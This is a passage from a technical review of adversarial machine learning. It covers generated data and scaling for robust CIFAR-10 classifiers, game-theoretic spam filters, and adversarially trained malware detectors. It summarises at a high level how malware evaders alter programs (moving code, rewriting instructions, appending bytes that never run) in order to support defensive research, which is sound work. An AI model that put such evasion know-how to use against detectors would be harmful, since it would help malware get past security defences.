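| 50 million | 395 | 35.5% | 35.5% |

Robust overfitting disappears with about 500,000 images or more. The error at the end of training falls by about 19 points from the first row to the last. Early stopping would have achieved 9 of those points without any new images. The other 10 are an improvement over the best network this procedure could produce from the original data.

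Adding generated images shrank the robust generalization gap by more than it reduced the test error, because the network also made more errors on attacked training images. Early stopping narrows the gap in the same way. Without generated images, the training loss approached zero, and the researchers put the final gap at nearly 60 points. That figure must be a little too high, since the gap can't exceed the robust test error, which was about 55%.

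At 50 million images, the gap narrows partly because the network rarely saw the same generated image twice. Generated images made up 70% of each batch, or about 14 million over the whole run. The network's error on a generated image it hasn't seen before is the same as its error on fresh images from the generator, so even a bad network would show almost no gap on that part of the training data.

The table doesn't rule out another explanation, that repeating the real images fewer times was enough to prevent robust overfitting. The network saw each real image 400 times in the run without generated images, but only about 120 times in the other runs. A further experiment with 20 million generated images is evidence against this explanation. Training six times as long, with about 480 passes over each real image, lowered the final robust test error from 36.2% to 32.7%, with no late rise. Without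 generated images, doubling the training time made even the best version slightly worse.

Increasing the number of images from 500,000 to 50 million reduced the error by less than 2 points. Wang, Pang and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity, which is plausible. With 50 million images and longer training, a network of the same size reached an error of 32.8%, while one with about seven times as many weights reached the record of 29.3%.

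### What a generator can and cannot add

A generator trained on 50,000 images contains no information about photographs beyond what comes from those images and its design. Training the generator, sampling from it and training the classifier are together one procedure for producing a classifier from 50,000 labelled images, so the sample size in Schmidt and colleagues' theorem is still 50,000.

Even so, the best robust test error on CIFAR-10 fell from 42.9% to 29.3%. The training images already contained enough information for that 13.6-point improvement, but adversarial training used them badly. The success of generated data therefore supports the view that the training procedure is at fault, although researchers usually present it as evidence of a shortage of data.

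Two other findings support this reading. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the images of each class and added samples from it to the training data. The samples were extremely blurry but still lowered the robust test error by 0.9 points. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that training the classifier to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model improved robustness beyond what the generated images achieved. The diffusion model had evidently learned things from the data that adversarial training missed, and the classifier picked up only some of them from the generated images.

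On Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, by contrast, information from outside the training set mattered much more. When Wang, Pang and colleagues trained the generator only on Tiny ImageNet's own training images, the robust test error fell from 78.4% to 76.6%. With a generator trained on the full ImageNet, and no extra training of the classifier, it fell to 68.7%.

A poor generator can also make the learner solve a game on the wrong distribution. Gowal and colleagues trained networks on generated images alone, then attacked them on new images from the same generator and on real test images. With BigGAN, an older generator, the robust error was 5% on new BigGAN images and 57% on real ones. With the diffusion model, the errors were 36% and 42%. The BigGAN solution generalized very well to new BigGAN images, but those images were too easy and too similar to one another.

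Researchers usually measure a generator's quality by its FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. When Wang, Pang and colleagues cut their diffusion model from 20 sampling steps to 5, its FID rose from 1.8 to 35.5, and the classifier's robust test error rose from 36.7% to 42.2%. But FID is only a rough guide to the classifier's robustness. In Gowal and colleagues' comparison, the generator StyleGAN2 had a slightly better FID than the diffusion model but produced a less robust classifier, perhaps because it had partly memorized the training set.

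### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how much robustness more images and larger networks could still buy. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on between 5 million and 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted the loss on attacked test images with the formula

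L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. B and E also depend on the generator's FID. With few exceptions, each network saw each image only once, so the formula describes learners that could hardly memorize anything.

As D grows, the formula's second term vanishes but the first does not change, so adding data alone eventually stops helping. With good generators, the best use of a larger computing budget is to increase the number of weights and the number of images at about the same rate, each roughly in proportion to the square root of the budget. By this standard, the previous record network, with 267 million weights, was too large for its data. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same computing budget, had a robust test error of 28.4%, compared with 29.3% for the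 larger network.

Their best network was trained on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million distinct generated images and the real training set. Its robust test error was 26.3%, the record in 2024, and its error on unaltered images was 6.3%. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust networks with ordinary ones, counts 98 CIFAR-10 networks for this evader on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for such results, none newer than 2024. A later entry from that year, or a result outside the leaderboard, may have beaten 26.3%, but there is no sign of another jump like those of 2021 and 2023.

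Under the fitted formula, robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with a perfect generator and unlimited computing power. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still cites that plateau in its review of scaling results. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times what Bartoldson and colleagues' best network needed. They equate this to some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available at the time. An extrapolation that far could easily be wrong about the exact plateau, but it is more convincing as evidence that scaling up the present method is impractical.

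### Attacked images that change their meaning

Some of the remaining error may come from altered images that don't clearly match their labels. AutoAttack fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to classify the altered versions. The researchers called an image invalid unless two of these four judges, or one confident human, gave the original label. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. About 39% of those were deceptive, meaning they clearly showed something else, such as a deer labeled "horse".

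If people classified all the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be about 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. Excluding the invalid images lowers the network's robust error from 26.3% to 20.5%. The study is small, and the judges had an advantage because the attacks targeted the network rather than them.

The match between the two 90% figures doesn't rule out a better classifier. The benchmark counts the original label as correct however the altered image looks. A classifier designed around the evader's limit could therefore answer "horse" for a horse picture that now resembles a deer, provided the evader couldn't have made the same image from a real photograph of a deer. Yang and colleagues observed separation between classes in standard datasets, which suggests that such a classifier exists for the images in those datasets, though it may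 not be desirable. If an alteration has changed what the picture shows, the fault lies in the perturbation set, and more training data won't fix that.

### Telling a shortage of data from a faulty procedure

Changes to the training procedure can also reduce robust overfitting on the original 50,000 images. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained a student network to match a teacher network's probabilities on attacked images instead of the usual labels. A teacher from the most robust epoch of an earlier run reduced the student's robust overfitting, but a teacher from the end of that run made the student overfit more.

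Lee and Chung trace the difference to images that a given type of network can't learn to classify robustly. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks and counted the training images that all 60 misclassified at their most robust epoch. The count was 8,979 for a small network and 1,559 for a large one, so the images aren't simply corrupt. A teacher that is confident about these images causes the student to memorize noise, but an uncertain teacher doesn't. This supports Dong and colleagues' emphasis on hard images. Lee and Chung's proof assumes that such images are extremely rare, but in their experiments these images made up between 3% and 18% of the training set.

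Robust overfitting thus seems to need both a sample small enough for the network to revisit many times and a training procedure that pushes the network to fit every image confidently. So far, more data has reduced the lowest achievable error by more than changes to the procedure have. For a ResNet18, ReBAT++ improved on early stopping by 4 points. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, the error of a network of the same type fell from 49.4% to 41.5% with 100 million generated images, though it also trained five times as long.

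A decisive experiment would start from several million real, labelled images and hide most of them. Researchers would then train the same network, with the same attack and number of weight updates, in four ways:

- on 50,000 real images with plain adversarial training;
- on the same 50,000 with the best remedies for robust overfitting;
- on the same 50,000 plus millions of images from a generator that saw only those 50,000;
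- on millions of real images.

If the second or third network's lowest robust test error came close to the fourth's, the small sample would have held enough information, and plain adversarial training would have failed to use it. If only the fourth did well, more data would have been needed. High error in all four would suggest a problem with the network's capacity, the optimization or the perturbation set. The researchers would also have to report the error on attacked training images, to show how much of any narrowing in the gap came from a worse fit to the training data.

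Two studies have run parts of this experiment on SVHN. Extra real images cut the robust test error by 45% in Carmon and colleagues' experiment, while 50 million generated images cut it by 17% in Wang, Pang and colleagues'. The larger cut from real images may reflect an actual shortage of data, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the evader could change pixel values by up to 4 levels in the first experiment and 8 in the second.

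All these experiments use images, so it is unclear how far their results apply to spam or malware. Self-training should be feasible there, because defenders can collect unlabelled messages and files in bulk and ordinary classifiers can label many of them well. Generated data is harder to use, because a slightly wrong program may not run at all, whereas a slightly wrong image is still a useful training example.

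## Whether evaders in use play the game that was solved

The guarantees so far assume that fresh examples come from the same distribution as the training sample, and that the evader keeps to the perturbation set U(x) that the learner trained against. Both assumptions are doubtful in security work, because spam and malware change from month to month and the defender has no complete list of the alterations an evader can make.

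Drift, a change in the distribution, does limited harm if most of the distribution stays the same. Suppose a spam filter has a robust test error of 5%, and a new campaign then makes up a tenth of all mail while the rest keeps its old distribution. Even if the filter misses the whole campaign, its robust error is at most 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. The harm from an alteration outside U(x) has no such limit. The filter that handled ten rewordings of every message missed all spam once a spammer found an eleventh.

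### Spam filters tested on later mail

Brückner and colleagues tested their equilibrium filters on four collections of email in chronological order:

| Collection | Emails | Period |
|---|---|---|
| An email service provider | 169,612 | June 2007 to April 2010 |
| Public mailing lists, with spam from a spam trap | 128,117 | April 1999 to May 2006 |
| The researchers' own mail | 108,178 | August 2005 to March 2010 |
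| TREC 2007, a public benchmark | 75,496 | April to July 2007 |

Their two filters, Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine (SVM), are equilibrium versions of standard linear classifiers. The baselines included ordinary logistic regression, an ordinary SVM, and Invar-SVM, which is trained against an opponent that makes the worst-case deletion of up to 25 words from each spam message.

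Brückner and colleagues trained each method on 20 different samples of the older mail and divided the later mail in each collection into 20 consecutive blocks. They scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of spam a filter catches with the share of flagged messages that are spam. Over the 80 blocks, the Nash SVM was significantly better than the ordinary SVM in 65 and significantly worse in 2. Nash logistic regression was better than ordinary logistic regression in 59 and worse in 5. The advantage was clearest on the service provider's mail and slight on TREC 2007. They suspect that TREC 2007 covers too short a period for its training and test mail to differ much.

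These results show that the Nash filters perform better on later mail, but not that they perform better against evasion. The spammers in the archives were trying to get past other filters and never encountered these. Later mail also differs from earlier mail for reasons unrelated to evasion, such as new products, senders and topics.

A second experiment controlled the opponent's behaviour. The learner trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages. The opponent received a separate sample of the same size from the same period and either left it alone or altered it according to its own half of the equilibrium. The F-measures for logistic regression were:

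| Collection | Unaltered mail: ordinary filter | Unaltered mail: Nash filter | Altered mail: ordinary filter | Altered mail: Nash filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service provider | 95.7% | 92.4% | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Mailing lists | 98.7% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 97.6% |
| Researchers' mail | 96.1% | 94.4% | 90.3% | 91.2% |
| TREC 2007 | 98.0% | 97.9% | 95.5% | 96.1% |

The computed equilibrium carries over to a fresh sample here, since the Nash filter does better on altered messages that weren't in its training sample. But on average, Nash logistic regression lost about 1.4 points on unaltered mail and gained about 1.2 on altered mail. The Nash SVM did better on balance, losing 0.5 points and gaining about 1. The opponent was also fairly weak, because it played a strategy computed in advance instead of the best reply to the filter it faced.

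The Nash filters' advantage over the ordinary ones was largest for small and medium training samples and shrank as the number of training messages grew towards 3,200. Some of the benefit may therefore come from better use of scarce data, as with any good regularizer. Computing the equilibrium took up to 150 times as long as training the corresponding ordinary filter.

### How well the spam game matched its assumptions

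Brückner and colleagues also ran their algorithms repeatedly from random starting points. The runs always reached the same equilibrium when the regularizers satisfied the uniqueness condition, and still did when the regularizers fell short of it by a factor of up to four. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

They also found that the computed opponent barely changed legitimate mail, although the model allowed it to. This matches real senders of legitimate mail, who rarely rewrite it to get past a filter. On the service provider's collection, the opponent in Nash logistic regression added or deleted about 54 words per spam message and fewer than 2 per legitimate one.

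The opponent's strength was much harder to establish. One parameter sets the opponent's penalty for altering mail, and the researchers hoped to estimate it from the newest training data. They trained on the 2,000 oldest messages, tuned on the next 2,000 and tested on the rest. The parameter had almost no effect on results for the tuning mail but a strong effect on results for the test mail, so they couldn't find the right value from the tuning mail. They concluded that estimating it is difficult without labelled mail from the future or separate knowledge of the senders. The learner's regularization parameter was easier to tune this way.

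They didn't establish that real spammers behave like the computed opponent, and they say that they can't be certain of it.

### Opponents who leave the equilibrium

Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested what happens when the opponent doesn't play as the game assumes. They extended the spam game so that both players draw their strategies from probability distributions, trained a linear SVM at the resulting equilibrium, and compared it with the ordinary SVM, the Nash SVM and Invar-SVM.

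For spam, the researchers used TREC 2007 and represented each message by which of 1,000 informative words it contained. They drew training and validation messages from the first 5,000 emails and about 2,000 test messages from the next 5,000. For malware, they collected 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless PDF files and described each by 114 structural keywords, again training on earlier files and testing on later ones. The attacker knew the classifier exactly and made the most damaging changes possible within a limit that the researchers gradually raised. In PDF files, the attacker could only add content, because removing content might disable the malware.

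The measure was the share of attacks detected when the classifier wrongly flags 1% of legitimate items. Without an attack, all four spam filters did very well. As the attack grew stronger, the randomized SVM and Invar-SVM detected more of it than the ordinary SVM did, but the Nash SVM did not. The PDF results were similar, except that the randomized SVM and Invar-SVM detected slightly less malware when there was no attack.

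This almost reverses the earlier ranking. On archived mail, the Nash SVM had beaten Invar-SVM in 57 blocks and lost in 3, and Invar-SVM had done slightly worse than an ordinary SVM. Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the spam result to how the classifiers distribute their weights. Invar-SVM and the randomized SVM rely on many words about equally, so an attacker has to change more of them. That helps against an attacker who targets the most influential words, but it doesn't necessarily help with ordinary changes in later mail. A filter's rank on an archive is therefore poor evidence of its rank against an evader who responds to it.

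The experiment is a less severe test of unexpected attacks than it appears. The researchers chose each classifier's parameters by its average performance under attack on the validation set, so they tuned those parameters for a different attack from the one the classifier was trained for.

Rota Bulò and colleagues also question the value of a unique equilibrium. The usual way to guarantee uniqueness is to strengthen the regularizers, which weakens one or both players in the model. If the simulated evader is too weak, the learner can leave the boundary around legitimate items loose enough for a real evader to exploit. Their randomized SVM performed well even where the equilibrium might not be unique.

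### Malware detectors that train under attack

*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) treats training a malware detector as the same kind of min–max game that Mądry and colleagues used for images. Its detector works on yes-or-no features of each file. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, by Lucas, Pai and colleagues, does the same for neural networks that read a program's raw bytes. This is harder because a careless change to a single byte can stop the program from running.

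The researchers used 278,316 Windows programs, about half of them malicious, and three known attacks that change a program's code without changing its behaviour. One moves pieces of code, another replaces instructions with equivalent ones, and the third adds bytes that never run. To test a detector, they ran each attack on 100 malicious files from outside the training set. The attacks could use full knowledge of the network and up to 200 rounds of changes. An attack succeeded if the file's score fell below the threshold at which the detector flags 0.1% of harmless files.

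| Detector | Moving code succeeds | Rewriting code succeeds | Adding bytes succeeds | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96.1% |
| Trained on moved code | 14% | 15% | 65% | 94.8% |
| Trained on all three attacks | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91.2% |

The second row averages four training runs with different numbers of attack rounds. Training on moved code protected the detector against rewritten code almost as well as training on all three attacks did. It protected the detector far less against added bytes, which still defeated it about two-thirds of the time.

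Training against a less thorough attack than the test attack still worked well, as long as the training attack chose its changes to mislead the network. Moving code at random during training lowered the success of the moving attack only from 90% to 78%. Training with one round of misleading changes lowered it to 30%, and ten rounds lowered it to 9%, even though the test attack used 200 rounds.

Lucas and colleagues also tested the detector trained on all three attacks against alterations that neither it nor the original detector had trained on, such as renaming or adding sections of a file. It correctly classified 49% of the altered files, compared with 23% for the original detector. Some of the files that evaded detection might not have worked in practice, because five of the seven types of alteration occasionally broke the program.

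The number of different source files also matters. Earlier work attacked only 200 files, while Lucas and colleagues prepared 126,009 for alteration. They warn that a detector trained on many altered versions of a few files could memorize the bytes that the attacks never change. It would then recognize every altered training file but remain vulnerable to altered versions of new files. More versions of the same files would not help, because they would not add independent examples.

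### Training on examples that could not exist

Realistic attacks are slow, so engineers are tempted to train on faster ones that change a classifier's numerical inputs without checking that a real message or program could produce the result. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested this shortcut on text, network traffic and malware in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022).

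For text, the cheap attack misspelled words and the realistic one replaced words with synonyms. For traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the cheap attack was projected gradient descent, and the realistic one kept related measurements consistent, such as the number of packets and the number of bytes. For Windows malware, the cheap attack was again projected gradient descent, while the realistic one altered the files themselves and ran them in isolation to confirm that they still worked. The table gives the accuracy of each classifier under the realistic attack:

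| Task | No training under attack | Trained on the cheap attack | Trained on the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris data) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training against unrealistic attacks fully protected the classifier from the realistic attack on botnet traffic, but gave practically no protection on malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the difference to how the attacks change the classifier's inputs. On botnet traffic, both attacks changed the same measurement most and pushed examples in nearly the same direction. The cosine similarity between their changes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.88 and 0.97. On malware it was 0.39, and the realistic attack also made much larger changes than the unrealistic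 one.

Increasing the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. The researchers conclude that if such examples don't help in small numbers, they never will. A fourfold increase is weak evidence for this, but there is good reason to expect little from adding more, because the learner is solving a game with the wrong perturbation set. A larger sample only makes its solution to that game more accurate.

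Training against one realistic attack sometimes improves robustness to another. On offensive tweets, training against one synonym attack raised accuracy under a different synonym attack from 18.5% to 45.0%, while training on misspellings raised it only to 28.0%. The 95.2% for malware is weaker evidence about new attacks, because the training and test examples came from the same attack.

Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, argue that the value of adversarial training against real malware remains poorly understood because earlier studies examined factors in isolation, such as how realistic the altered examples are or how confidently they fool the detector. The results above support this. Lucas and colleagues found that an incomplete search can be good enough, and Dyrmishi and colleagues found that an unrealistic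 one can be useless, but the two studies used different detectors, files and attacks. Comparing the size of the two effects would require varying both the completeness and the realism of the search on the same detector.

### Four causes of failure

When a detector does worse in use than in training, the drop in performance can come from sampling error, a weak search during training, a kind of attack the learner didn't anticipate, or drift. The single-threshold malware detector illustrates how to measure each. As before, harmless files score between 0 and 0.4 and malware between 0.6 and 1.

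Suppose the known alterations can lower a malware score by up to 0.15, but the search used in training finds reductions of only 0.10. The lowest malware score in the sample is 0.62, so the learner sets the threshold at 0.52, the highest value with no errors under the training attack. Evaders later discover a new kind of alteration that lowers scores by 0.25. Malware also changes over time, and its scores before any evasion now range from 0.55 to 0.95. An engineer could test the detector in five steps, changing one thing at a time:

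| Test | Malware missed | Cause of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Training files, training attack | 0% | |
| New files from the same period, training attack | 5% | sampling error |
| The same new files, full search of the known alterations | 17.5% | weak search in training |
| The same new files, new kind of alteration | 42.5% | unanticipated attack |
| Files from the later period, new kind of alteration | 55% | drift |

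The four increases add up to the whole loss of 55 points. The largest, 25 points, comes from the unanticipated attack. Collecting more old files would recover at most 5 points.

An ordinary test on unaltered files would not detect drift here, because every later malware file still scores above 0.52. Drift matters only because the later files start closer to the threshold, so the evader doesn't have to lower their scores as far. Testing a detector on later files is therefore not enough unless the engineer also runs the evasion attack on them.

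Each step needs some care with real data:

- To measure sampling error, the new files have to be independent of the training files. If variants of the same malware appear in both sets, the detector can recognize them and the error will look too small.
- To measure the effect of a weak search, the engineer can give the training attack more rounds or more starting points. The alterations themselves must stay the same, or the result will also include the effect of a different attack.
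- A held-out attack must play no part in choosing the detector's settings. The engineer should also confirm that the altered files still work, since a broken program that escapes detection does no harm.
- To separate drift from a later period that is simply harder, the engineer can train a second detector on an equally large sample of later files. If the second detector does well on other later files under the same attack, the first one failed because its data were out of date.

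The order of the steps can affect the result. With real data, drift may add little loss under the training attack but much more under a new one, so measuring its effect under both is worthwhile. Small test sets also limit how finely an engineer can divide the loss among the steps. With 100 files and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, although testing every attack on the same files makes the comparisons more precise.

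None of the four main studies made all of these measurements on one detector. In Brückner and colleagues' controlled experiment, the test messages came from the same period as the training messages, which excluded drift, but their test on later mail combined the effects of drift and the spammers' actions. Rota Bulò and colleagues tested on later items both with and without an attack. The strong results on unattacked spam suggest that sampling error and drift did little damage by themselves, but they can't show how much damage drift added once the attack began. Lucas and colleagues kept the test files fixed and changed the attack, which isolates the effect of an unanticipated attack but can't reveal drift. Dyrmishi and colleagues' comparison shows the harm from training on the wrong alterations, but it doesn't separate the effect of their direction from that of their size.

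### Preparing for more attacks

A learner can prepare for unanticipated attacks by training against a larger perturbation set, but this can reduce its accuracy on unaltered data. When Lucas and colleagues let the training attack add up to 5% to a file's size instead of 1%, the share of unaltered malware that the detector caught at the same false-alarm rate fell to 17%. Attacks also succeeded more often against this detector than against the one trained with the 1% limit, even when attackers could add 5%.

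Training on several kinds of attack did less damage, but the share of unaltered malware that the detector missed still rose from 3.9% to 8.8%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much malware is disguised. If the disguise moves code, training on all three attacks lowers the attack's success rate from 90% to 14%, so the trained detector misses less malware overall once about 6% of malware is disguised this way. If the disguise only rewrites instructions, the success rate falls from 26% to 13%, and the break-even share is about 27%. These estimates assume that the 100 test files are typical of malware in use, which is doubtful because the test included only files that the original detector classified correctly with high confidence.

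For attacks that move or rewrite code, Lucas and colleagues found that training a detector on one attack alone gave the best protection against that attack. They therefore suggest combining several detectors, each trained on a different attack, but they didn't test the combination. It would have to withstand an evader who alters one file in several ways to fool most of the detectors at once.

Realistic attacks also take much longer to compute. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware experiment, the realistic attack took about 45 seconds per example and the faster one 0.002 seconds. Lucas and colleagues estimated that one pass through their training data with the original version of the rewriting attack would take about 31 years on a single worker. They reduced adversarial training to between one and ten days by limiting the rounds, speeding up the code and running more than 140 workers on 13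 servers. They also tried a faster method that changes the most influential bytes without keeping the program usable. It gave some protection against all three attacks, but detection of unaltered malware fell from 96% to 86%. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, a follow-up by the same group, notes that testing robustness also takes a lot of computing time because it too requires many altered files.

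In *How to train your antivirus*, Cortellazzi, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied a model that a well-known antivirus company uses to judge programs by reports of their behaviour. They found that adversarial training had to be adapted before it could be applied there.

### Retraining on new attacks

Retraining can deal with both drift and new attacks, but only after the defender has collected and labelled examples of them, and the old detector remains exposed until then. Brückner and colleagues suggest treating regular retraining as a series of games, in which the learner adds the opponent's latest moves to its data before each round. A guarantee for one round gives little assurance about the next if the opponent changes its methods in between.

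Adding a batch of evasive files to the training data can also fail. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) reports that retraining generally made neural networks harder to evade, but for some networks, adding more altered malware made evasion easier again, with evasion rates of up to 79%. The effect depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the original networks.

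A defender who retrains only on the latest attack also risks returning to a classifier that an evader has already beaten, as the learner repeatedly did in Balcan and colleagues' example of alternating best responses. Keeping earlier attacks in the training set and testing every new detector against them can reduce this risk, but the training set then grows with each new attack, and each later round takes more computation.
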